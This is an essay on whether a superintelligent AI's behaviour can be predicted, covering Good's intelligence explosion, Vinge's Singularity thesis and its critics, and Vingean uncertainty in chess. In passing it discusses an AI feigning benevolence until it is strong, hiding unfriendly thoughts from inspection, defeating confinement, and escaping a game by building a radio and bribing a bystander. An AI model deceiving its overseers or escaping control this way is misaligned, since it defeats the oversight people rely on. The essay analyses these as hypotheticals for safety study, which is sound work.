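# Can the behaviour of a smarter-than-human AI be predicted before it exists?

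## What is being predicted, and what the words mean

A superintelligence is a mind that clearly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Writers on the subject usually have a machine in mind, and its builders would have to decide whether to switch it on before seeing what it does. With most inventions, engineers can test a prototype and build another if it fails. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that "if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do." Turing mentioned cutting the power at strategic moments as one way to keep such machines subordinate.

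Later writers have been less willing to rely on an off switch. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) contrasted a cautious investor in a toll bridge, who assumes half the expected traffic, with a cautious engineer, who assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. By the engineer's standard, he argued, designers should not count on someone pulling the plug if the first version goes wrong, and should aim for zero unrecoverable errors. That standard may be too strict, but anyone who accepts even part of it has to base the decision to go ahead on what people can know beforehand.

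People often make a milder version of this decision. Suppose a woman wants to contest her late father's will. She knows no inheritance law, so she hires a lawyer whose methods she cannot follow, and she signs the engagement letter before he has done any of the work. Her difficulty is much like that of the machine's builders, except that she can dismiss the lawyer later, which makes her position much more comfortable.

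### Good's argument and the seed AI

The best-known argument for expecting machines far beyond human ability comes from the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) opens with the passage in which he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation leaves out that condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass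 Our Own?* includes it. A large part of the current dispute is whether anyone could know in advance that a machine meets the condition.

The philosopher Chalmers set the argument out as three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human; and if so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. The argument also assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, and Chalmers grants that someone might deny this. It does not assume faster hardware, and Chalmers treats a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster processors, as logically separate.

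Good's argument is weakest where it assumes that the improvement keeps repeating. J. S. Hall, writing on self-improving programs, notes that a mind able to build its own equal need not be capable of improving itself without limit. That objection is partly met because Good's machine starts with an advantage over its human designers, but each machine after that would still have to find a design better than itself, and the gains could shrink. When Anders Sandberg surveyed the field in 2010, he found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur" (quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*).

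A seed AI is an AI that people build to start such a process. It can understand and improve its own design, and it may begin below the human level. Yudkowsky (1999) says in *Re: AI*, a message to an online discussion, that he invented the term. He describes an AI that rewrites its own source code and architecture to become more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to do so again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new hardware. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko is a modest precedent. It consisted mostly of heuristics, rules of thumb written as code, some of which spliced and altered others. Many of the results crashed, and Eurisko discarded them and kept running. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky worked for, describes Eurisko as self-improving in a limited domain and incapable of reaching human-level general intelligence.

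Self-improvement makes the builders' decision harder, because people will end up living with a later machine than the one the builders examine. Good recognised this problem in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In his view, given in the abstract, a theory of the brain would partly explain the first machine's behaviour. Of the later machines, which earlier machines would design, he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

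### Five things one might try to predict

"Can anyone predict what it will do?" has no single answer, because people who ask it have different things in mind.

The narrowest target of prediction is a single action. A client does not know which motion her lawyer will file on Tuesday or what he will ask the first witness, and she would need him less if she did.

She may still have good grounds for expecting him to win, which is a forecast about the outcome of many actions. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a thermostat that turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72. Someone with no idea what the weather will be can predict that the room will be at about 73 this afternoon without knowing which of the two will run. Yudkowsky generalises this by defining goal-oriented behaviour as acting differently in different starting states of the world, in ways that steer many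 possible starting states into a much smaller set of end states. Predicting an action requires knowing both the starting state and the rule that links states to actions. To predict the outcome, it is enough to know the small set of end states and have reason to believe that the device is strong enough to reach it. The forecast of 73 degrees would fail on a day too hot for the air conditioning to keep the room at that temperature.

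The same conduct can serve different goals. The lawyer may want to win for his client, or he may want a long case and a large fee, and for the first few months he could write identical letters either way. Yudkowsky uses the term Friendliness for the disposition one would hope to find in a machine, which is to act in ways that humans would recognise as benevolent. The term covers any design that reliably produces such conduct, whether or not it copies a human mechanism such as the instinct for friendship.

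Capabilities are what the lawyer could do if he tried. We might ask, for example, whether he could handle a will that involves property in two countries. Good's argument is almost entirely about how capable machines may become, and very little about what they would use their capabilities for. Capability forecasts have a mixed record on dates. Chalmers lists Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and an estimate of 2021 that Yudkowsky made in 1996 and later abandoned.

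The last and broadest target is the state of the world afterwards. A client who correctly predicts the verdict may still not know whether her brothers will ever speak to her again or what will happen to the house, because those things depend on many people besides the lawyer. Good was confident enough about capability to give a date, but organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his remark that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". Many writers call the arrival of superintelligence the Singularity, and some use the word in a stronger sense, to mean a point past which forecasts based on human history fail.

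One of Yudkowsky's examples, which he believes he first heard from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, shows that an observer can predict some of these targets correctly and still miss others. Someone asks a very powerful AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing equipment to work on it, and humanity dies in the process. An observer could have known the AI's goal exactly, judged its capabilities correctly and forecast that it would work on the problem to the end, and still have failed to predict the most important outcome, human extinction.

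A forecast can also concern a whole class of systems. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) proposes a theory intended to predict the general behaviour of self-improving programs. Such a theory could succeed without predicting what a given program will do next.

### Unpredictable, inscrutable, incomprehensible

Complaints that advanced machines are unpredictable, inscrutable or incomprehensible often appear together. A system is unpredictable if people cannot say what it will do, inscrutable if they cannot see why it does it, and incomprehensible if they could not understand the reason even if someone told them.

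A lottery machine is unpredictable only in the sense that nobody can say which ball will drop out in a single draw. Any engineer can explain how the machine releases a ball, and anyone can forecast that each ball will come up about equally often over thousands of draws.

A sealed music box is the reverse, predictable but inscrutable. Its owner knows exactly what tune it will play but has never seen the mechanism, which a watchmaker could open the lid and explain in ten minutes. A person's behaviour can be predictable to a dog but incomprehensible. If a dog's owner leaves the house at eight every weekday to earn money for a mortgage, the dog can learn the timetable, but no explanation could make it understand the mortgage.

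An action that is incomprehensible to a person is also inscrutable to her, because she cannot see a reason that she could not understand under any explanation. An action can also be inscrutable without being incomprehensible, as the music box shows. Better instruments and franker explanations can remove inscrutability, but they help with incomprehensibility only where someone can break a large reason into pieces that a person can follow one at a time.

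All three properties also depend on the observer. The lawyer's advice to settle on Thursday may baffle his client but make sense at once to a second lawyer, whom she can pay to check it. A superintelligence would by definition be better than every human at nearly every kind of reasoning, so there might be no human expert who could check its advice. People might still be able to follow some of its reasons, just as a cleverer lawyer's argument is often easy to follow once he has found it.

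### Proof, inspection and testing

Verification means establishing that a system has a stated property, and there is more than one way to go about it.

A proof derives the property from a description of the system. Suppose the money in dispute sits in an account that pays out only when both the client and the lawyer sign. It follows that the lawyer cannot empty the account alone. The client doesn't need to predict what he will do, because the conclusion covers every action open to him, including those that would never occur to her. But the proof guarantees this only if its premises are true, and they are false if the bank ignores its own rule or the lawyer forges her signature. The proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down, so it doesn't rule out the lawyer losing the case.

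A specification is an exact statement of what a system is supposed to do, and it is hard to write one for the things people care about most. MIRI observes that the instruction to maximise human happiness sounds simple because it contains few words, yet a machine might satisfy it by rewiring people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

Inspection means looking at the design or the workings and judging from them. The client can read her lawyer's drafts and ask why he dropped a claim. How much inspection reveals depends on whether the reasons for the behaviour are visible, and they may not be, even in a very simple device. Yudkowsky notes that a thermostat program with the numbers 72 and 74 written into it keeps a room at 73, although "73" may appear nowhere in the code. An inspector would have to work out the target temperature from what the program does with the other two numbers.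 Yudkowsky also thinks a careful designer should assume that the AI's thinking is opaque, and that the AI would probably succeed if it tried to hide unfriendly thoughts.

Testing means running the system and watching what it does. The client might give the lawyer a small dispute over a boundary fence before she trusts him with the estate. Nobody needs to understand a system to test it, but tests bear directly only on the cases tried. If a system passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, provided that future cases resemble the trials. That is not enough for a designer who must avoid even one unrecoverable error, and future cases are least likely to resemble the trials when a new machine is much more capable than the old one or has much more power to act. MIRI adds that a weak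 AI with almost any goal might do best by feigning benevolence until it is strong, in which case good test results would be weak evidence of how it will behave later. Yudkowsky proposed much harsher trials called wisdom tournaments. The testers would shut down half of the AI's mind, feed it false information, plant bugs in its code and switch off its safeguards, then see whether it still made the right moral decisions.

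The most pessimistic view of what people can know in advance is that they can foresee nothing useful past the arrival of superintelligence, a claim familiar from Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity. A second view is that people can foresee outcomes even when they cannot foresee actions. A third is that people should set forecasting aside and trust a design because it is open to inspection. A fourth is that the builders of a self-improving AI need only show that it is as good as a human, though Yudkowsky set a higher bar in 2001, saying that ideally the AI would be plainly more trustworthy than any human before it became superintelligent. People who hold these views disagree about what certain impossibility proofs in mathematics and computer science establish, whether a property survives when a machine rewrites itself, whether anyone can understand a trained neural network well enough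 to judge it, and how much the behaviour of earlier systems reveals about the next one.

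## The claim that the Singularity cannot be predicted

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist, first encountered the problem while writing science fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* published in 1966, follows a chimpanzee whose intelligence researchers have raised to a human level. The natural sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment, but Vinge later recalled that he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it and told him that he couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else.

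Campbell was talking about fiction, but Vinge came to think forecasters had the same trouble. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that the writers who try hardest to work out what technology might do had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their careful extrapolations reached it soon. He expected greater-than-human minds within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. They might come through AI, computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. When they arrived, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded". He could describe what would happen a month or two later only by analogy to the rise of humankind.

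In other statements, which his critics liked to quote, he went further and called things past that point "completely unknowable". This is the unpredictability thesis, the claim that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after superintelligence.

Vinge does not keep to this claim in his 1993 essay. He predicts that a superhuman machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits, that plans to confine it would fail, and that a posthuman world would still have jobs for minds of roughly human ability. He also says that people have some freedom to set the initial conditions, though he admits that it may not be obvious how to use it. He would have no basis for these claims if what follows the Singularity were completely unknowable.

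In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that "singularity" had come to cover three separate claims, which he called Verticality (technology starts to advance extremely fast), Superintelligence (people create minds smarter than any human) and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three, and it wasn't clear which were part of the definition. Bostrom accepted that the first two might be true but doubted Unpredictability, and he regretted that some people had made it part of the word's meaning.

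Vinge's grounds for Unpredictability also need to be considered separately, because each fails for a different reason. He thought that nobody can do a smarter mind's thinking for it, that we are to such a mind as animals are to us, and that events will move too fast for anyone to follow.

### Writing a character smarter than yourself

Campbell's remark, turned into an argument about the future, goes something like this:

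1. To know what a smarter mind will do, you must work out for yourself what it would choose.
2. If you could do that reliably, you would be as smart as it is, and by assumption you are not.
3. So you do not know what it will do.
4. Once such minds exist, the state of the world depends on what they do.
5. So you know nothing about the state of the world once they exist.

Yudkowsky described nearly this argument, without defending it, in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, he wrote, you would have to play at its level. The essay sorts ideas about the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The Accelerating Change school, which he associates with the inventor Ray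 Kurzweil, holds that technology feeds on itself and therefore speeds up. Its strong claim is that this progress follows curves smooth enough for us to predict when new inventions will arrive. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, in which he put Good and himself, is Good's argument. Its strong claim is that the improvement keeps building on itself until it reaches superintelligence.

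Vinge's view is called the Event Horizon school. Its core claim is that smarter minds will make the future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after that point, the event horizon, is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky complained that people mix this school with other schools of thought about the Singularity without noticing that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who predicts 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is forecasting past the event horizon and assuming that smarter minds won't speed anything up.

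The argument has a gap between step 3 and step 5. Step 3 is plausible if "what it will do" means the mind's exact choice, and writers now call a version of that claim Vinge's Principle. Step 5 follows only if the observer knows nothing about what the mind will do, and the earlier steps don't show that.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, addressed the same gap at the symposium by defining prediction as assigning unequal probabilities to different possible futures. A prediction in this sense doesn't require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Clinton would beat Dole, but anyone who followed the campaign could give him a very high probability of winning.

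Someone who believes step 5 would then have to say that all futures are equally likely, and it is hard to see how, because the odds depend on how the futures are listed. If the list is "humans survive" and "humans do not survive", each has a probability of one half. If survival is divided into survival on Earth, survival in space and survival as computer programs, there are four futures, and giving them equal odds raises the probability of survival to three quarters, though nobody has learned anything. Complete ignorance therefore does not justify any particular set of odds. A believer in step 5 could refuse to give odds at all, but would then have nothing to guide a decision either.

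Nielsen suggested that forecasters could begin by ruling things out, since the limits set by physics and mathematics apply to every mind. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is one reason to think that even a superintelligence won't signal faster than light. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so many other limits may be discoverable without new physics. Nielsen also cited Succinct Circuit Value, a problem that a computer could solve in principle. Complexity theorists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently, and even a modest instance would take more time and memory than anyone could supply.

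Nielsen conceded that limits like these are arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions. This is a large concession, because knowing that machines can't send messages into the past is little help to someone who wants to know whether humans will survive. His examples show that we can know something about the Singularity, but they do much less to show that we can know anything useful.

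Bostrom tried to predict more by starting from what the new minds would want. He argued that people will build the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence its values, and that its technology will let it make the world fit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each value has what Bostrom called an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. His track hypothesis is that history will follow one of a fairly small number of tracks to its end, with matter throughout colonised space rearranged into whatever structures hold the most value. On any track, he expected colonisation to spread outwards as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he thought forecasters could use economics to predict some of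 what they did.

This forecast depends on several assumptions. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but said that this would take a serious mistake. If serious mistakes are likely, there are many possible tracks, because there are far more ways to get a value wrong than to get it right, and we can no longer use the opinions of influential people to predict which track to expect. (Some of the grounds for prediction that he gave later do not depend on the builders getting the values right.) The hypothesis also assumes that one value wins. Bostrom pointed out that even someone who knew which value would win might be unable to work out what would maximise it. For example, they might not know what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible. Even so, Bostrom's forecast, unlike Nielsen's limits, is about the things people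 most want to know, and it rests on premises that can be disputed.

### Goldfish, dogs and butterflies

Vinge said, in words that Hanson quoted at the symposium, that humans would be to posthumans as goldfish are to us, "permanently clueless". In his 1993 essay, Vinge distinguishes weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would produce a single human insight. If we are in the dog's position, more time and effort will not help us predict what a strongly superhuman mind would do.

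Hanson replied that the comparison puts all creatures on a single scale and assumes that none of them can understand a creature much higher up. In his view, how well one mind understands another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds in general. Goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans acquired a general language. According to our best theories of language, logic and computation, general systems can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and they differ sharply from much more restricted systems. On this view, people and posthumans are both general, while goldfish are restricted. Hanson expected that if the best account of the new minds needed new concepts, people could learn or even invent them. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only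 a few years of serious work.

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, made a similar argument. He said that a person seems able to act as a universal computer, so a superior mind would differ from us roughly as a Pentium differs from an older processor, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. But he granted that there could be ideas whose parts we don't have the memory to hold.

That exception may be bigger than he thought. A schoolgirl with unlimited paper and patience could carry out every step of Deep Blue's calculation by hand, but she would not find out its move until long after the game was over, and she might still not see why the move was good. The distinction between general and restricted systems is about what a mind can do with unlimited time and memory, but a forecaster has limited time. Hanson's argument gives good reason to think that people could understand a superintelligence,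 at least in outline, if someone explained it to them well, but less reason to think that they could work out the explanation before the superintelligence exists.

In the open discussion, Hal Finney, a programmer, questioned the other half of the comparison, saying that insects are not as clueless about humans as people suppose. A butterfly behaves as if a human were just another large animal to avoid, and this crude model works reasonably well for the butterfly's purposes. Lice and cockroaches have done very well living alongside humans. Similarly, people might be able to predict the posthuman behaviour that matters at the human level without understanding any of the thinking behind it.

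Finney's point is good but not very comforting. The butterfly's rule covers children with nets but not the farmer who ploughs up the meadow. The cockroach didn't foresee kitchens either. It happened to be suited to them, while many species whose habits suited us less well have gone extinct.

In his reply to the symposium, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson on the goldfish. He was relying on intuition, some of it based on guesses about what superhuman minds would be like. He said that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He described a creature whose self-aware part is no deeper than a human's, but whose decisions draw on vastly more unconscious work. To us it would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We can easily picture such a creature, but it would be hard to predict because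 we couldn't see the unconscious work that makes it superior.

### Change too fast to follow

Vinge expected the change to come very quickly. He argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could, because they can try things out in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave us about as far behind as we left the animals. He thought the old human rules might go "in the blink of an eye", and that the event that triggered the change might surprise even the researchers involved. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) defined a hard takeoff as a transition that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. Most practical forecasting involves making a guess and correcting it after watching what happens, and a hundred hours would leave little time for correction.

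Hanson doubted that the transition would be fast. He argued that a smarter workforce makes some production cheaper and raises output once, but does not by itself permanently raise the growth rate. The easiest improvements also come first. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, and computers had been making engineers more effective for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because design tasks got harder as engineers got better. Max More, a philosopher, added that a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". These are reasons to expect a slower transition, but they do not rule out a fast one.

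Even if Vinge is right about the speed, the end of the process may still be predictable. A man who knocks a glass off a table can't follow its path, but he knows it will reach the floor. If Bostrom's tracks exist, they lead to the same places however fast history moves along them. Speed takes away the chance to revise a forecast, so it becomes more important to have a good one beforehand.

Yudkowsky's contribution to the symposium gives a reason for pessimism that would apply even to a slow transition. When people picture life after the Singularity, he wrote, they keep their default assumptions and imagine one thing changing. Those defaults come from observed norms, which result from long chains of causes that begin in evolution, the physics of everyday objects, or the game theory of mortal agents. He claimed that none of these would survive, and that any argument about life afterwards would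 have to be one you could program into an AI that started with no assumptions. He answered the question of what life would be like with "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects the question.

The test is useful, and a lot of casual forecasting fails it. Someone who predicts that superintelligence will lower lawyers' fees assumes there will still be clients, courts and money. But the laws of physics would pass. Yudkowsky complained that everyday matter wastes computing power, because a basketball in flight uses septillions of tiny elements to work out one simple integral. That is a reason to expect a superintelligence to rearrange the basketball, but the rearranged matter would still obey the deeper laws that Nielsen wanted to reason from. Yudkowsky's remarks on game theory were only questions, such as whether there would still be conflicting goals or limited resources.

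He also forecast confidently that the Singularity comes to every race that doesn't destroy itself first, that it is rapid and complete, and that it is good, because superintelligent minds would be better at working out what is right and more likely to act on it. The last forecast assumes that there are moral truths and that a mind that discovered them would be moved by them. He admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality is arbitrary. He has since called everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete. Vinge replied that he felt great emotional resonance with the piece, and that this ought to make him careful, because many successful ideologies had also included the claim that something was both good and inevitable.

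The computer scientist Nick Szabo later objected on his blog that unpredictability is ordinary. If a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, he wrote, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. Futurists have a bad record in any case, so a future they can't foresee would be nothing new.

One of his readers replied that people predict a great deal about markets and weather. Shares tend to gain value over the long run, with occasional extreme swings. Scientists argue about whether the climate will warm by zero degrees or five, but nobody thinks it might warm by a million. The reader has the stronger argument here. Markets and weather are predictable in the long run, like the lottery machine, but Vinge worries that the process producing the outcomes is about to be replaced.

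In the same discussion, Szabo gave examples that are harder to answer. He asked how many people in the 1440s had pictured a society in which most people could read, or how many in the early 1950s had foreseen life after the sexual revolution. The regularities themselves changed in both cases, and he saw no singularity in either, only complex changes that took time. Even so, a sensible person in 1440 could have correctly predicted that people two centuries later would bake bread, marry and dislike paying taxes, because those people would still be human and have much the same needs. The minds that matter after the Singularity may not be human or have similar needs, so Yudkowsky's warning about default assumptions applies most strongly to them.

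### What Vinge kept

The strong thesis says that we know nothing about the world after the Singularity and cannot learn anything about it. Bostrom argued that, if this is so, nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect that world, and nobody has a reason to try to make the Singularity turn out well. (Anyone who prefers the present world would still have a reason to delay it.) The researcher Anders Sandberg, whom the novelist Damien Broderick quoted at the symposium, complained that too many discussions stop at the remark that nobody can predict anything, much as religious believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". Hanson agreed that "unknowable" had become a mental block, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those of his fans who regularly criticized people for attempting any analysis.

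None of this shows that the thesis is false, since a discouraging claim can still be true. But it is a problem for anyone who holds the thesis and also gives advice about initial conditions, as Vinge did in 1993. Vinge barely contested the point. He replied that he liked speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition turned out to be slow, doing so was "a matter of life and death".

He also restated his position in a much weaker form, saying that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that it would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He explained to Broderick that the word "singularity" was a metaphor for the place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. That description may well exist, so the metaphor makes a much weaker claim than the image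 of an opaque wall. He called the mild form of his claim very credible, but said that his intuition still favoured the strong one.

Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* on 7 September that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object much to the new wording. Nine days later, sounding more exasperated, he concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Hanson's complaint has some merit, because such a weak claim is hard to criticise. Vinge still kept to it in his 2005 talk, which described what lies beyond the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before" and said that nothing need become infinite.

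The strong thesis, that nothing useful can be known, has no good argument behind it. Campbell's point is about exact choices, the goldfish comparison leaves out abstract thought, and speed affects how long people have to correct a forecast, not the outcome. The weaker claim is much stronger, and Bostrom, who did as much as anyone to attack the strong thesis, accepted a good part of it. He wrote that someone might know which value would win but know little about the details of the world it produced, or know a lot about that world in the abstract but be unable to imagine living in it. For example, a forecaster could correctly predict that the universe would end up containing as much pleasure as possible and have no idea what that pleasure would feel like. Bostrom allowed that, in this sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

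## Predicting the outcome without predicting the actions

Campbell's point about exact choices is the part of Vinge's case that has lasted. Vinge's Principle limits it to rich enough domains, where you cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than you will do. Many people who accept the principle also believe that the smarter an agent is, the more confidently you can predict the outcome of its actions. Both can be true, but the second belief helps only an observer who already knows certain things about the agent, and possibly nobody knows those things about a superintelligence.

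### Why nobody can predict Deep Blue's every move

The principle rests on the point about Deep Blue that Yudkowsky described: anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did, by making the moves they predicted. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, adds that this applied to Deep Blue's programmers too. To write a program that played better than they did, they had to give up the ability to say where it would move. Anyone who approves the design of a smarter successor is in the same position. (Yampolskiy has since turned similar reasoning into a proof.)

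The argument is sound but narrower than people tend to think. It applies only to predicting every move, and even a weak player can predict some of them. When Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move, a child who knows the rules can predict that move. This doesn't make her a champion, because strong players win by choosing well when they have more than one legal move.

The argument also applies only in domains where the smarter agent has room to do better. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can force a draw, so no machine can outplay them. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a domain as rich if more computing power keeps yielding improvements on the best solution so far. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because people have explored all of it. A good combination lock isn't rich either, because only one number opens it and no wrong number is closer than another. A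 smarter agent that has to guess does no better than anyone else.

Even these exceptions have limits. We can predict a tic-tac-toe machine's play only as long as it has no moves except the ones on the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical machine that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

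The principle also allows prediction with a machine's help. Someone with an exact copy of Deep Blue could predict its move by running the copy from the same position. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could even do the calculation on paper, but, like the schoolgirl, they would finish long after the game. Copying doesn't help people predict what a superintelligence will do before they build one, because the copy would itself be a superintelligence. They would also have to give it everything the original was going to see and hear.

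The principle doesn't work in reverse either, because an agent can be hard to predict without being smarter than we are. Arbital notes that an AI might surprise humans by searching a part of the problem that they find hard to handle, while being less competent overall. Most stories about programs that do something unexpected fit this description. For example, a satnav can surprise its owner by directing him into a river, but this doesn't show that it is smarter than he is.

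### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. A forecaster who knows only the rules can give each of them a probability of 5 per cent. Exactly one of the 20 will be played, so he is certain to be well calibrated, which means that things he calls 5 per cent likely happen 5 per cent of the time. Calibrated forecasts are therefore possible even when Vinge's Principle rules out knowing the move.

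Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* introduces a second player, RandomBlue, to show how little the forecaster can learn about the game from these odds. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities the forecaster gave for Deep Blue. If he gave every move 5 per cent, RandomBlue in effect rolls a twenty-sided die. His forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players and equally well calibrated for both. But if he plays against them, he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

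A simplified game shows how this is possible. Suppose it contains ten critical positions, each with 20 legal moves, of which only one avoids defeat. RandomBlue finds the safe move one time in 20, so its chance of finding all ten is one in 20 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If Deep Blue can search far enough ahead, it finds all ten. In every position, the forecaster is still right to give each move a 5 per cent chance, whichever player he faces. He knows that Deep Blue will play the safe move, but not which move that is.

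So the forecaster's beliefs about the result include information that his beliefs about the moves leave out. The odds on each move are all there is to know about how RandomBlue plays, and anyone with enough time could calculate its odds of winning from them. They don't fully describe how Deep Blue plays, because it chooses moves by how good they are, and the forecaster can't work that out. With unlimited computing power, he could find the safe move himself. He would then give Deep Blue a nearly 100 per cent chance of playing it, and his forecasts for the two players would no longer match.

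In what Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty, an observer who becomes more convinced of an agent's ability becomes less sure of its next action but more sure of the result it will reach.

A surprising move should also change a forecaster's expectations in opposite directions depending on which player makes it. Imagine a forecaster who knows some chess and gives only 1 per cent to a move that seems to throw away a rook. If Deep Blue plays it, he should expect to lose sooner than he did before. Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest, so it must have rated this one above the move he thought best. His favourite may have been worse than he believed, but it is more likely that the odd move is much better than he believed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, he learns nothing new about its quality. The move still looks bad to him, and RandomBlue picked it by chance, so he can expect to win sooner.

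This reasoning is risky when the forecaster is wrong about which kind of player he faces. Someone who treats every strange move as brilliant will be slow to notice a fault in the machine. A belief in an agent's ability must be testable, and if the forecaster can't test it against the moves, he must test it against the results. In the blog post *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what it meant for him to believe that Garry Kasparov was a better chess player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and his guess at the next move would have been the same for both men, the best one he could find. But he expected the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and a win for Mr. G would have been evidence against his belief.

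Chess players put numbers on this kind of belief. In the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player whose rating is *d* points above the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula contains nothing about openings, style or any particular move.

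However, the ratings come from past games. A new player has no rating, and nobody could calculate one from a description of her brain. Comparing a superintelligence to an opponent rated thousands of points above us may be a good analogy, but it isn't based on past results.

Actions are even harder to forecast in the real world than in chess. A chess forecaster can assign odds to a complete list of legal moves, but a forecaster in the real world may not have the right option on his list at all. *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over some of its surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because it relies on facts about the world that they don't know. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win in ways that we couldn't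 recognise even after a glimpse of them. The householder could still correctly forecast that a visitor from our century would make the house cool, but they couldn't say how cool, or name a temperature that the visitor could not reach.

### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky's other example in the 2008 post is a lift to the airport from a local friend in a city he doesn't know. At each junction he has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is sure they will reach the airport, even without knowing where in the city they started. He finds this odd because we usually predict things by picturing the present and running it forward, and here he can predict the end of a process without being able to predict any of the steps.

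Some of his readers didn't think it was odd. One pointed out that a pinball is certain to end up in the hole at the bottom, however unpredictably it bounces, and asked whether gravity was "really such a genius". In *Seq Rerun: Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, another reader made the same objection using coins. Nobody can predict a single toss, but over many tosses about half will be heads, even though the coin isn't trying to achieve anything.

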